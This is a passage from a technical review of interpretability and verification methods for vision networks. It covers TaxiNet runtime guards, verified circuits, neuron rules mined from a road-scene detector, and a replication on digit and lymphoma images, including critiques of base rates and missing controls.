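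The computed probability of a safety violation was lower with the guard than without it. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the probabilities but do not state the size of the reduction in their text. This is evidence for the engineering claim, and the guard works without anyone knowing what the neurons respond to.

But the guard could lower the probability either by giving the controller better estimates or by ending more runs before anything goes wrong, since a stopped aircraft cannot leave the taxiway. With a rejection rate of 17.9% and a limit of three rejections in a row, the chance of an abort is 0.179³, or about 0.6% per step, which adds up to about 44% over 100 steps. A guard that rejects 17.9% of images at random would be a useful control, because it would cause just as many aborts in the model without improving the estimates. Any safety gain beyond that control would be due to the rules.

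The model also assumes that each new reading has the same probability of passing, regardless of the aircraft's position or whether the last reading failed. This is unlikely, given the runs of frames that satisfy the same rule for incorrect behaviour. If a blue line on the taxiway triggers a rejection, it will probably still be in view a fraction of a second later, and the real system would then abort more often than the model predicts.

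The same calculation could measure the value of a concept rule. An engineer could reject every image that satisfies the rule for "centre line absent", make a new error table and recompute the safety probabilities. Since that rule had a recall of only 12% on the validation images, it might miss most of the images it should reject.

### From mined rules to proofs

A rule can be precise on test images and still fail on images that nobody has collected. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a rule has no exceptions. Kadron and colleagues wanted to prove their rules for Boeing's network, but verifiers such as Marabou could not handle its combination of convolutions and ELU neurons, which apply a smooth curve to negative sums. They tried training a simpler network on the same data, but it did not reach good accuracy, so they turned to TinyNet, a network for the same task that reduces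 each camera image to 16 by 8 brightness values.

For each sequence of consecutive images satisfying the same rule, the team recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel. They then used Marabou to try to prove that TinyNet's cross-track output stays within 10 m for every image that satisfies the rule and whose pixels lie within these limits. They obtained proofs for 33 of 111 sequences with at least five images. They obtained none for random sequences of safe images that did not share a rule, which suggests that the rules group images the network processes in similar ways.

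These proofs limit the network's output but not its error, so TinyNet could estimate 2 m when the aircraft is 9 m from the line and still satisfy the property. Kadron and colleagues chose this weaker property because a verifier cannot check whether an estimate is correct without the true position, which nobody knows for every possible combination of pixel values.

### Circuits and their guarantees

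Hadad and colleagues did not need a true position because they compared a network with a part of itself. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers propose is responsible for some behaviour. In the TaxiNet experiments, the components are filters, the sets of weights that each produce one channel. To test a circuit, the researchers keep its filters working and replace the outputs of all other filters with fixed values, which is called patching. The circuit is faithful if its output stays close to that of the full network.

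Write f_G(z) for the full network's output on image z, and f_C(z | α) for the circuit's output when the other filters have the fixed values α. Let Z be the set of all images in which every pixel is within ε of the same pixel in one of the reference images x₁, x₂ and so on. A circuit is input-robust with tolerance δ if, for one fixed choice of α such as all zeros,

|f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every image z in Z

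The other guarantee keeps the reference images fixed and varies the patched values instead. A circuit is patching-robust if

|f_C(xⱼ | α) − f_G(xⱼ)| ≤ δ for every xⱼ and every α that the other filters can produce on an image in Z

This addresses a common objection to setting filters to zero, which is that the network may never see such values in normal operation.

A good explanation should also be small, but "as small as possible" has several meanings. In a toy example from the paper, the correct output is a binary input x₂. One component outputs x₂, two others both output x₁, and the network combines them so that the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one of the three makes the output wrong, so the circuit is locally minimal. But removing both components that output x₁ leaves only the one that outputs x₂, and the output is still correct. A circuit is subset-minimal if no combination of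 its components can be removed while keeping it faithful, and cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components.

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and try removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the guarantee still holds. They prove that this search ends in a subset-minimal circuit under three conditions. The search must check both guarantees together, the patching region must contain the input region, and any mixture of activations from different images in the patching region must also be possible from a single image there. They checked the guarantees separately in their TaxiNet experiments, so this result does not apply to the TaxiNet circuits.

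### How the verifier covers a continuous region

Even a tiny region around an image contains infinitely many images, so no program can test them one by one. Instead, the researchers combine the full network and the circuit into one larger network that takes a single input and returns both outputs. They then use a verifier, α,β-CROWN, to check whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the full network receives the varying image and passes the activations of its non-circuit filters to the circuit, which processes the fixed reference image.

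Suppose, as an invented example, that an image has just one pixel x, between 0.4 and 0.6, and that the full network computes

f_G(x) = 2·max(0, x) + 0.5·max(0, x − 0.5)

The circuit keeps only the first term. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the second term lies between 0 and 0.05, which proves that the outputs never differ by more than 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.04, the circuit would pass a test at x = 0.4 and x = 0.5, where the difference is zero, but fail at x = 0.6. In larger networks, such bounds loosen from layer to layer, so the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each separately. Hadad and colleagues gave the verifier 45 seconds per TaxiNet query and recorded the answer as unknown if it needed longer.

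### Results on the public TaxiNet

The network in these experiments shares its name and task with Boeing's, but little else:

| | Boeing's TaxiNet | Public TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 360 × 200 pixels, colour | 27 × 54 pixels, one channel |
| Numbers per image | 216,000 | 1,458 |
| Convolutional layers | 5 | 2, with 4 filters each |
| Dense layers, including the output | 100, 50, 10 and 2 neurons | 20, 10 and 1 neurons |
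| Type of neuron | ELU | ReLU (negative sums become zero) |

A proof applies only to the exact weights the verifier analysed, so the circuit results do not transfer directly to Boeing's network or to the concept rules mined from it. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models, and Boeing's network is much larger than the one they verified.

They built 100 groups of three test images, using only images where the network's error was below 0.2, and searched for one circuit per group. The tolerance δ was 0.92, the network's root-mean-square error over its data. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked only the three images at each step, with the removed filters set to zero. They then used the verifier to check whether the resulting circuits were faithful over the whole region. Circuit sizes are given as the average number of filters,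 out of eight.

| Guarantee | Region size ε | Size, sampled search | Sampled circuits that were robust | Size, proven circuits | Time per proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.001 | 5.76 | 62.2% | 6.07 | 202 s |
| Input | 0.005 | 5.77 | 9.5% | 6.82 | 180 s |
| Input | 0.010 | 5.78 | 2.0% | 7.91 | 271 s |
| Patching | 0.005 | 5.78 | 93.0% | 4.60 | 221 s |
| Patching | 0.010 | 5.78 | 57.1% | 5.41 | 176 s |
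| Patching | 0.030 | 5.78 | 27.0% | 6.04 | 95 s |
| Patching | 0.050 | 5.77 | 0.0% | 7.07 | 89 s |

The sampled search took less than a tenth of a second per circuit. All proven circuits are robust by construction, and the percentages for sampled circuits leave out the few cases where the verifier timed out. Replacing the removed filters with their average activations instead of zero improved patching robustness somewhat, except at ε = 0.050, where again none of the circuits passed.

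The failure of the sampled circuits is the most useful finding for anyone who tests explanations. More than 90% of the circuits that matched the network on their three images differed from it by more than the tolerance on some input within ε = 0.005 of those images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.005 is little more than one of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. However, the verifier looks for the worst case, which random camera noise might rarely produce.

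The proven circuits are less impressive as explanations because they leave out so few filters. At ε = 0.010 they contain 7.91 of the eight filters on average, so in most cases the circuit is the entire set. Even at ε = 0.005, the search could remove only about one filter in eight. With a stricter tolerance of δ = 0.5, the average rises from 6.82 to 7.75 filters.

In the patching rows, the circuits average only 4.60 filters at ε = 0.005 because the other filters' activations vary too little within the region to move the output by more than 0.92. Those filters may still matter for taxiing. As ε approaches zero, the patched values approach the ones the filters would have produced anyway, so patching changes less and less, until even an empty circuit passes. Hadad and colleagues report one empty circuit in a related experiment on handwritten digits.

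### Beyond the proven region

Each such region contains only images that look almost identical to one of the three reference images. A shadow across the runway, a different heading or light fog changes many pixels by far more than 0.01, so the proof does not cover the conditions an engineer would most like to check. Enlarging ε is a poor remedy, because the region would fill mainly with noise patterns that no camera produces, and the circuit would soon include every filter. An engineer could instead define the region by a realistic change, such as a shadow of varying darkness at a given place, and have the verifier check every degree of darkness.

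A circuit can also be proved faithful when the network is wrong, because it has to match the network's output, including its errors. Choosing images with an error below 0.2 excluded the cases that would matter in a failure investigation. A circuit is also a list of filters without names. It supports a limited use claim, that these filters are enough to reproduce the output near certain images, but testing whether any of them responds to the centre line requires images with concept labels.

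## Neuron rules for a road-scene object detector

Gopinath and colleagues also applied Feature-Guided Analysis (FGA) to street scenes, which vary far more than runway images. One image may show a dozen cars and a crowd, while another shows an empty road. The network was YOLOv4-Tiny, a small object detector with 37 layers, 21 of them convolutional. They trained it on nuImages, a public collection of about 93,000 images from six cameras on cars in Boston and Singapore.

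They looked for rules in layer 28, using 2,000 images to extract the rules and another 2,000 to validate them. The layer has 798,720 neurons, compared with 100 in the largest TaxiNet layer they searched, because FGA treats every position in every channel as a separate neuron. A layer with 512 channels on a 52-by-30 grid, for example, would have exactly 798,720 neurons, and a grid of that shape would suit the wide images in nuImages. Layer 28 had about 400 neurons for each extraction image, while TaxiNet's largest dense layer had fewer than one neuron for every two images.

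### From labelled objects to labelled images

Annotators had already drawn a box around each object in nuImages and assigned it one of 23 classes. Many objects also have an attribute. A pedestrian may be moving, standing, or sitting or lying down, and a vehicle may be moving, stopped or parked. Gopinath and colleagues used these annotations as concept labels instead of labeling images by hand as they had for TaxiNet.

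A decision tree needs one label per image, however, and a single image may contain both parked and moving cars. The paper does not spell out the conversion, but the natural one is to count a concept as present if at least one object shows it:

y(image) = 1 if at least one object has the attribute, and 0 otherwise

Under this definition, an image with one distant pedestrian gets the same label as an image of a crowded crossing. The label also omits each object's position and any link to the boxes that the detector draws. Suppose an image shows two pedestrians and the detector finds only one. A rule that outputs "pedestrian present" is correct for this image, but it does not explain why the detector found one person and missed the other. The rule would still be correct if the detector had missed both, because the label comes from the annotators, not the network's output. An engineer investigating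 a missed pedestrian would need an explanation of that part of the image and the boxes around it.

The layer's size creates a related difficulty, because each neuron responds to a particular area of the image but pedestrians can appear almost anywhere. The average adult in nuImages is 71 pixels tall in an image 900 pixels high, according to Dataset Ninja, a website that publishes statistics on image collections. The longest rule in the study has 29 conditions, so it can refer to at most 29 of the 1,560 positions on the 52-by-30 grid. Neurons in late layers respond to more than their own grid square, but such a rule may still miss pedestrians in unusual places. Giving the tree only the highest activation in each channel would cut the 798,720 inputs to a few hundred and make the rules less dependent on position.

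### The eight rules

The team extracted one rule for the presence and one for the absence of each of four concepts. In each case they kept the pure leaf with the highest recall on the extraction images. Formica and colleagues reprint the results in their replication study:

| Rule's conclusion | Conditions in the rule | Recall, extraction images | Precision, validation images | Recall, validation images |
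|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving pedestrian present | 21 | 48% | 72% | 29% |
| Moving pedestrian absent | 15 | 40% | 74% | 29% |
| Parked vehicle present | 10 | 25% | 71% | 20% |
| Parked vehicle absent | 29 | 43% | 70% | 32% |
| Pedestrian present | 25 | 57% | 70% | 35% |
| Pedestrian absent | 14 | 41% | 77% | 22% |
| Vehicle present | 20 | 75% | 91% | 59% |
| Vehicle absent | 11 | 50% | 69% | 31% |
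| Average | 18.1 | 47.4% | 74.25% | 32.1% |

These figures differ slightly from the original paper's text, which gives a precision of 69 to 74% and rules of 10 to 25 conditions. Two of the eight rules have higher precision, 77% and 91%, and one rule has 29 conditions. The precision range in the text may leave out the two most precise rules. The correction published in May 2023 changed only some authors' affiliations and the spelling of one name, so it does not resolve the difference. Formica and colleagues use the wider range, 69 to 91%, again in their 2026 paper on combining rules.

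Gopinath and colleagues find it striking that so few conditions, out of so many neurons, reach this precision. But the rules still make many mistakes. Of the images that satisfy the "pedestrian absent" rule, 23% contain a pedestrian, so a monitor that relaxed the car's caution whenever this rule applied would be wrong almost one time in four. Recall is also low, and the team proposes to improve it by using several rules for each concept. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so the recalls of their rules add up, although the extra rules might be less precise.

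### Comparing a pair of rules without the base rate

As with the centre-line rules, these precisions mean little without the base rates. If 90% of the images showed a vehicle, the 91% for "vehicle present" would be only one point above its base rate, while the 69% for "vehicle absent" would be 59 points above its base rate of 10%.

The paper does not report base rates for the validation images, but one useful quantity does not require them. Let b be the base rate of a concept, P₁ the precision of its "present" rule and P₀ the precision of its "absent" rule, all in per cent. A constant guess of "present" is right for b per cent of the images, and a constant guess of "absent" for the remaining 100 − b. The gains over guessing are therefore

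gain of the "present" rule = P₁ − b

gain of the "absent" rule = P₀ − (100 − b)

and when they are added, b cancels out:

total gain = P₁ + P₀ − 100

The totals below are arithmetic on the reprinted precisions, not results that either team reported.

| Concept | Calculation | Total gain of the two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Moving pedestrian | 72 + 74 − 100 | 46 points |
| Parked vehicle | 71 + 70 − 100 | 41 points |
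| Pedestrian | 70 + 77 − 100 | 47 points |
| Vehicle | 91 + 69 − 100 | 60 points |

The calculation assumes that both rules were tested on the same validation images and that every image counts as either "present" or "absent". Rules that captured only noise would be right about as often as constant guesses, so their total gain would be close to zero. The lowest total here is 41 points, which is good evidence that layer 28 carries some information related to each concept. But different splits between the two rules can give the same total. For vehicles, the gain could be 30 points each, or 5 for "present" and 55 for "absent".

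### What the published counts reveal

Most published statistics for nuImages count objects. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives about 165,587 annotated people and 332,637 vehicles in the training and validation data. Dataset Ninja reports that 61.4% of pedestrians are moving and 53.2% of vehicles are parked. Neither percentage is a base rate for images. If an image shows four pedestrians and each has an independent 61.4% chance of moving, the chance that at least one moves is 1 − 0.386⁴, or about 98%. Pedestrians who walk in groups don't move independently, but the example shows how much object percentages and image percentages can differ.

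Dataset Ninja also counts the images in which each class appears, which allows a rough estimate. Of the 83,724 images in the two parts of the collection with public labels, 40,241 show adults and 56,517 show cars, so at least 48% show a pedestrian and at least 68% a vehicle. Construction workers appear in no more than about 7,000 images and would raise the pedestrian rate to at most 56%. Children and police officers would probably add a little more. Trucks, buses and motorcycles could raise the vehicle rate considerably, depending on how often they appear without a car. The 85% in the table only illustrates a higher rate.

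| Concept | Assumed base rate | Gain of the "present" rule | Gain of the "absent" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 48% | 22 points | 25 points |
| Pedestrian | 56% | 14 points | 33 points |
| Vehicle | 68% | 23 points | 37 points |
| Vehicle | 85% | 6 points | 54 points |

The "vehicle present" rule has the highest precision of all eight rules, but its gain over a constant guess could be the smallest. The "pedestrian present" rule, with a precision of 70%, gains about 14 to 22 points. Moving pedestrians cannot be more common than pedestrians in general, so the "present" rule for moving pedestrians probably gains at least about 15 points. These estimates assume that the 2,000 validation images resemble the whole collection. A random sample of that size would usually differ from the collection by no more than about two points, but the paper does not describe how the team drew the sample.

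Given the pedestrian base rate of 48%, about 480 validation images would satisfy the "present" rule, and about 336 of those would show a pedestrian. About 297 would satisfy the "absent" rule, and about 229 of those would show no pedestrian. Neither rule would apply to the other 1,223 or so images, 61% of the total. With samples this large, the total gain of 47 points has a margin of error of only about six points, if the images are independent.

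The precision would not carry over to ordinary driving, even if the neurons responded in the same way. The makers of nuImages chose about 75% of the images because an object detector found them difficult, with special attention to rare classes, and drew only the rest evenly from the recordings. At a base rate of 48%, the "pedestrian present" rule applies to 35% of images with a pedestrian and to about 14% of images without one. On a road where only one image in ten shows a pedestrian, those same two rates would give

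precision = (0.35 × 0.10) / (0.35 × 0.10 + 0.138 × 0.90) ≈ 22%

An engineer who wants to use a rule on a new route would therefore need to estimate the base rate there first.

### Why the tree can always find pure leaves

The rules' perfect precision on the extraction images is weak evidence, since a tree can keep splitting until every leaf is pure, if necessary with one image per leaf. This fails only when images with different labels have identical activations, and two street scenes are very unlikely to match on all 798,720 neurons. In their 2026 experiments on other networks, Formica and colleagues found that every leaf of every tree was pure, so the purity requirement removed nothing.

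More importantly, a single split can produce a pure leaf by chance, but only a small one. Suppose that half of the 2,000 extraction images show a pedestrian and that all the activations are independent random noise. For any one neuron, the chance that the 20 images with the highest activations all show a pedestrian is a little under one in a million. But there are 798,720 neurons, and the 20 lowest activations would serve just as well, so there are almost 1.6 million chances to find such a split. We should therefore expect at least one neuron to isolate 20 pedestrian images. That leaf would have a recall of 2% on the extraction images. The actual rules have recalls of 25 to 75%, which is far too high for a single lucky split.

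Chance can distort a rule more near the end of a path, when only a few exceptions remain. A leaf might contain 300 pedestrian images and five images without a pedestrian. Among 798,720 neurons with random activations, about one will have all five exceptions among its 20 highest or 20 lowest activations. If the tree splits on that neuron, it loses 15 pedestrian images and obtains a pure leaf of 285. The extra condition has nothing to do with pedestrians, although it looks like part of the explanation. On new images, it would remove about 7% of the exceptions and 7% of the pedestrian images, so precision would not change.

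Something similar probably happened in the detector study. At a base rate of 48%, the "pedestrian present" leaf held about 547 extraction images without one exception. On the validation images, roughly 144 of the 480 that satisfied the rule were exceptions. If the true precision is near 70%, a leaf of 547 images would never be perfect unless the tree had selected its conditions to make it so. Neighbouring positions in a channel tend to respond alike, so the real activations are not independent and there are fewer truly different neurons. A second possible cause is that the detector was trained on the extraction images but not the validation images, so its activations tracked pedestrians more closely on the extraction images.

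Rules are less likely to fit by accident when a layer has few neurons. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a rule from a ten-neuron layer in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The rule covered 4,332 of the images used to extract it, and its precision stayed at 100% on the validation images. Digits are also much easier to recognise than street scenes, which may explain some of the difference, but the result is still a reason to try FGA on a reduced version of layer 28. Stopping the tree early and accepting leaves that are, say, 95% pure would also make the rules shorter, and they would probably be no less precise on new images.

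### Controls that would separate the explanations

Even a rule with no accidental conditions may respond to shopfronts and pavements instead of pedestrians, and testing it on the validation images would not reveal this. Several easy-to-run controls would help detect the problem.

The first thing to try is shuffling the 2,000 extraction labels among the images at random, learning new rules and repeating this many times. Any recall these rules achieve on the extraction images is due to chance, which gives a baseline for the 25 to 75% in the study. On the validation images, their precision should fall to the base rate, and the total gain of each pair should be about zero. If not, the evaluation probably has an error, such as images that occur in both halves. Shuffling would not expose a rule that relies on shopfronts, because it destroys the connection between shopfronts and the labels along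 with the real one.

To test whether the rules depend on training, the experimenter gives YOLOv4-Tiny random weights, runs the same images through it and learns rules from layer 28 again. Given what Hermann and Lampinen could decode from an untrained classifier, the gain for street scenes could be well above zero. If the untrained network's rules also gained 47 points for pedestrians, the original rules would not be evidence of what the detector had learned. A gain of only 10 points would suggest that training had made the concept easier to read from the layer.

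As a control, a tree can also learn from simple image statistics, such as the brightness and colour of each part of the image, without any network. This matters for nuImages because its six cameras have different views. Annotators marked the recording car itself on 13,605 images, or about one in six, which suggests that one of the cameras regularly captures its bodywork. A few neurons at the bottom of the image could be enough for a rule to separate that camera from the others. If parked vehicles were more common in side views than in rear views, camera position alone would help to predict them. Location may help too. The images come from nearly 500 recordings, so a random sample of 2,000 would include about four from each, and most recordings would contribute to both the extraction and the validation half. Keeping each recording in one half would prevent a rule from scoring well because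 it matches a particular street.

For pedestrians and vehicles, the detector's own output is a tougher baseline. An engineer can mark "pedestrian present" whenever the detector draws a pedestrian box above some confidence, then measure precision and recall on the same images. A reasonably good detector should beat 70% precision at 35% recall. If it does, a neuron rule would be useful mainly where it disagrees with the boxes, for instance when it reveals a pedestrian the detector missed. The study does not measure how often this happens.

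Movement and parking are more interesting because they are attributes rather than object classes. The moving-pedestrian rules gain almost as much as the pedestrian rules, 46 points against 47. The layer might encode posture, since a still image contains no motion, or the rules might only recognise pedestrians. Most pedestrians in nuImages are moving, so rules of the second kind would also do well at recognising moving ones. One could distinguish these explanations by testing the rules only on images with at least one pedestrian and comparing their precision with the base rate among those images. The parked-vehicle rules need the same test on images with at least one vehicle.

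Gopinath and colleagues report none of these controls for the detector, and they do not change any activation in layer 28 to see whether the detector's boxes change. In their replication, Formica and colleagues varied the network, its training data and the choice of concepts, but did not include shuffled labels or an untrained network. They could not rerun the detector study itself because the original team had not shared the trained network or its training settings. Because nuImages is public, another team could still train a new YOLOv4-Tiny and run the controls on it.

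## The replication on digits and lymphoma images

The taxiing and road-scene results come from one team, which ran its own code. In 2025, Formica and colleagues tried to check the results but could not rerun either experiment because they lacked Boeing's proprietary TaxiNet, the unshared detector, the list of the 4,000 street images, and the code for Feature-Guided Analysis (FGA). They therefore wrote their own version of FGA by adapting Prophecy, the tool that mines rules for correct and incorrect outputs. They applied it to two public image collections and released their code and data.

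Computer scientists call this a replication, meaning that a different team uses a different experimental set-up. It can show whether the method works on other kinds of images, but it can't confirm the original figures for shadows or pedestrians, because the digit and lymphoma collections contain neither.

### The new cases and their results

The first collection, MNIST, contains 70,000 small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Formica and colleagues downloaded a trained classifier, M-DNN1, with two convolutional layers and two dense layers. They chose fourteen concepts: the ten digits, two pairs that look alike ("2 and 7" and "9 and 6"), "Line" for the digits 1, 4 and 7, and "Circle" for 0, 6, 8 and 9.

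The second collection has 374 microscope images of lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Each shows one of three types: chronic lymphocytic leukaemia (CLL), follicular lymphoma (FL) or mantle cell lymphoma (MCL). The team cut every image into 1,376 patches of 36 by 36 pixels and used a trained network, L-DNN1, that classifies one patch at a time. The six concepts were the three types and the three pairs of types.

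For each concept, they kept the pure leaf with the most extraction images, as in the original study. When they had searched several layers, they took the rule with the highest recall.

| Case | Rules | Mean conditions per rule | Mean test precision | Mean test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (M-DNN1) | 14 | 23.4 | 99.63% | 60.30% |
| Lymphoma (L-DNN1) | 6 | 14.0 | 99.37% | 46.08% |
| Taxiing, original study | 12 | 3.5 | 76.65% | 61.88% |
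| Road scenes, original study | 8 | 18.1 | 74.25% | 32.13% |

Precision is more than 22 points higher than in either original case, and recall falls between the two original values. Formica and colleagues conclude that their results confirm the maturity of FGA and support its wider use in practice.

The rules for single digits are probably so precise because they predict something much easier. High base rates don't explain the precision, since only about one digit in ten is a 5, and the rule for "5", with a precision of 100%, gains about 90 points over always guessing "5". Small samples don't explain it either, since the digit test alone uses thousands of images.

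### Concepts that are also the network's answers

The network was trained to recognise the digit 5, so the digit is one of its outputs, unlike a shadow on a runway.

The way Formica and colleagues prepared the images makes the connection even tighter. Before building the trees, they removed every training image that the network misclassified. Write y for the true digit in image x and F(x) for the network's prediction. On the images that remain, F(x) = y, and therefore

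y = 5 exactly when F(x) = 5

The tree is supposed to learn whether a concept is present in the image, but its labels are now identical to the network's predictions. Labels for the combined concepts also come from the predictions, so "circle" means that the network predicted 0, 6, 8 or 9. Nobody checked the images for circles, so a 2 with a loop or a 4 with a closed top counts as having none. Formica and colleagues note that Crabbé and van der Schaar included 2 among the digits with a loop in earlier work on MNIST.

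The paper mentions removing misclassified images only from the training set, but its recall figures suggest they are missing from the test set too. The standard test set has 980 zeros, and no whole number of images out of 980 gives the printed recall of 85.80%. The recall figures for the other nine digits don't match whole numbers of images either. Formica and colleagues kept the misclassified images in their 2026 paper on combining rules, and every digit's recall there matches a whole number of images. For zeros, it is 838 out of 980, or 85.51%.

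Keeping those images made little difference to the averages for M-DNN1, which is unsurprising because the network misclassifies at most 4% of the images. Mean precision was 99.72% and mean recall was 59.55%. The main weakness is the use of output classes as concepts, and it remains whether or not the misclassified images are included.

On correctly classified images, using the network's prediction as a baseline identifies the 5s with 100% precision and 100% recall. The neuron rule for "5" has 100% precision but 73.50% recall, so it provides the same information about fewer images.

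Formica and colleagues consider a comparison with Prophecy meaningless because the two methods address different problems. That is true of Prophecy's rules for correct versus incorrect outputs, but Prophecy can also mine rules for when the network correctly predicts a given digit. On correctly classified images, that condition is the same as the replication's concept. Gopinath and colleagues published such a rule for "5" on another MNIST network. It uses ten neurons and 12 conditions, and has perfect precision and a test recall of 78.18%. The replication's rule for "5" also has 12 conditions and perfect precision, and its recall is less than five percentage points lower.

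### Rules built on the output scores

Some of the digit rules go further and use the numbers from which the network directly computes its answer. Formica and colleagues recorded M-DNN1's activations at three points. The first two are the values of the first dense layer before and after its activation function. The third is the last dense layer before its activation function, which the 2026 paper identifies as softmax. Softmax turns ten scores z₀ to z₉ into probabilities:

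p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₀) + e^(z₁) + … + e^(z₉))

The network predicts the digit with the highest probability, which is always the one with the highest score. If neuron 5 at the third point is the score for the digit 5, a rule can identify 5s by checking whether that score is high.

The published rules support this reading. Six of the ten digit rules come from the third point, and their first conditions are:

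| Digit | First condition | Conditions in the rule | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuron 1 > 4.34 | 15 | 99.90% | 90.17% |
| 2 | Neuron 2 > 6.21 | 12 | 99.57% | 69.62% |
| 3 | Neuron 3 > 7.00 | 16 | 99.69% | 67.36% |
| 4 | Neuron 4 > 6.38 | 22 | 99.60% | 77.74% |
| 5 | Neuron 5 > 6.68 | 12 | 100.00% | 73.50% |
| 8 | Neuron 8 > 4.54 | 18 | 99.81% | 61.63% |

In all six cases, the tree's first condition is a high value for the neuron whose number matches the digit. If the numbering had nothing to do with the digits, the chance of six matches would be one in a million. The last dense layer has ten neurons, and all the neuron numbers printed for the third point lie between 0 and 9. These neurons are very probably the network's outputs, one for each digit.

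Formica and colleagues print only the first and last conditions of each rule, but Gopinath and colleagues print their rule for "5" in full, and it shows how little such a rule adds. It requires neuron 5 of the last dense layer to be above 2,202.6 and sets an upper limit for each of the other nine neurons. Eight of those limits are below 2,202.6, and the other, for neuron 9, is 2,664. If the neurons are again the scores, an image that satisfies the rule can only receive the prediction 5 or 9.

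Now suppose that a rule's limits also exclude the 9, so that the network predicts 5 for every image that satisfies the rule. The rule's precision is then the network's accuracy on those images. Because the rule requires a high score for 5 and lower scores for everything else, the network is confident on most of them, and a good digit classifier is rarely wrong when it is confident. If the misclassified images have been removed, the precision is 100% by construction, whether the network recognises 5s by their curves or by a speck of dust in the corner of every image of a 5.

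The rules for 0, 6, 7 and 9 come from the first dense layer, so they do not use the scores directly. They have 22 to 33 conditions, compared with 12 to 22 for the other six digits, and their precision is just as high, between 99.31% and 100%. They show that a box around some of the layer's 128 activations is enough to isolate many images of one digit, which is a real finding about how the layer arranges its information. It is less surprising that the layer contains the information, since the ten scores are weighted sums of its outputs and everything the network needs for its prediction must already be there.

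### How the lymphoma patches were selected

A further problem with the lymphoma labels is that a pathologist's diagnosis applies to a whole image, and a given patch may show no sign of the disease. Janowczyk and Madabhushi (2016), in *Deep learning for digital pathology image analysis*, trained the published network on patches labeled by class. The predicted class of a whole image is the network's most frequent answer across all its patches.

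Formica and colleagues dealt with uninformative patches by keeping only those that the published network scored above 95%, which left 442,398 of the 514,624 patches (86%). They justify the filter by the network's accuracy of 96.58%. However, Janowczyk and Madabhushi report their accuracy of 0.97 for the 374 whole images, each classified by a vote among its patches. If the network were right about only 60% of the patches in an image, with independent errors, the vote would still almost always give the correct type. The accuracy for whole images therefore doesn't show that a confident answer about a single patch is correct.

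The filter also makes the test easier for the rules. L-DNN1 is the published network, so the patches used to test its neurons were selected using its own confidence. The 14% removed were those on which it was least confident, and a rule would probably make most of its mistakes on them. The road-scene test had the opposite bias, because nuImages over-represents difficult images. The gap between 99.37% and 74.25% therefore reflects this difference in difficulty as well as any difference in how well FGA works.

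A more informative experiment would use concepts that describe something inside the patch. In Janowczyk and Madabhushi's approach to lymphoma, a network learns from tagged patches without anyone first identifying structures such as cell nuclei. A pathologist would have good reason to ask whether the network still represents the size or spacing of the nuclei, which is an open question. Janowczyk and Madabhushi also warn that staining and scanning vary between laboratories. If most of the CLL images came from one laboratory, a rule for "CLL" could depend on the colour of that laboratory's dye and still have a precision of 99%.

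Such labels take a long time to make, which helps explain why the replication used classes. Annotating 12,000 nuclei for another task in the same tutorial took more than 40 hours, whereas the lymphoma and digit class labels come with the data.

### Architecture, training split and retraining

Precision hardly changed when Formica and colleagues tried other networks, but recall did. For digits they trained M-DNN2, which has very small dense layers, and M-DNN3, a version of the classic LeNet-5 with dense layers of 120, 84 and 10 neurons. For lymphoma they used L-DNN2, which adds a ReLU and dropout after each of L-DNN1's dense layers. (Dropout sets random activations to zero during training so that the network does not depend too much on any one neuron.)

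| Network | Mean test precision | Mean test recall |
|---|---|---|
| M-DNN1 | 99.63% | 60.30% |
| M-DNN2 | 99.84% | 76.41% |
| M-DNN3 | 99.55% | 82.26% |
| L-DNN1 | 99.37% | 46.08% |
| L-DNN2 | 99.64% | 83.98% |

These results come from one trained copy of each network, so differences in architecture are mixed up with chance variation in training. To see how much the training data matter, the team trained M-DNN3 on seven splits of the digits and tested L-DNN2 on five splits of the lymphoma data. Mean test recall ranged from 74.90% to 85.36% for M-DNN3 and from 67.43% to 90.06% for L-DNN2. The gap of about six points between M-DNN2 and M-DNN3 is well within this variation. The larger gaps probably reflect differences between the networks, although M-DNN1 and L-DNN1 had only one split each.

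Formica and colleagues had to retrain M-DNN3 because a later experiment required a computing cluster with an older version of TensorFlow. The architecture and concepts were the same, but the test recall of the "Circle" rule, meaning the share of digits with a circle that the rule covers, rose from 50.25% to 70.73%. For "2 and 7", recall rose from 74.74% to 92.55%. An engineer's conclusion about how much of a concept a single rule covers would therefore have depended on which copy of the network they used.

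Part of this instability comes from the tree, because FGA reports only the largest pure leaf, whose size can depend on a few images. Suppose a layer separates 5,000 of 6,000 images of a digit from all the others, giving a leaf with a recall of 83%. In a second copy of the network, three images of another digit fall in the same region. The tree has to split the leaf to remove them, and may divide it into pure leaves of 3,000 and 2,000 images. The best rule then has a recall of 50%, although the layer separates the digit almost as well as before.

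The lymphoma results suggest that this happens in practice. The test recall for "CLL & MCL" is 28.50% in the first paper and 53.22% in the second. Both papers use the same downloaded copy of L-DNN1, so retraining cannot explain the difference. The only change to FGA that the 2026 paper describes is that it keeps the misclassified inputs. A low recall for one rule is therefore weak evidence that a layer represents a concept poorly.

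### 375 combinations of digits

Formica and colleagues used the retrained M-DNN3 to test how much the choice of concept matters. They ran FGA on all 375 combinations of two, three or four digits and ranked them by recall on the training images. The table shows three of the ten best combinations and the four that the team had chosen for their visual similarity.

| Concept | Recall, training images | Test recall | Test precision |
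|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 6 (first place) | 98.09% | 97.91% | 99.37% |
| 4 and 9 (second place) | 96.72% | 96.18% | 98.90% |
| 1 and 6 (tenth place) | 94.29% | 93.82% | 99.54% |
| Line (1, 4, 7) | 93.42% | 92.81% | 99.69% |
| 2 and 7 | 92.53% | 92.55% | 99.32% |
| 9 and 6 | 87.94% | 87.78% | 99.18% |
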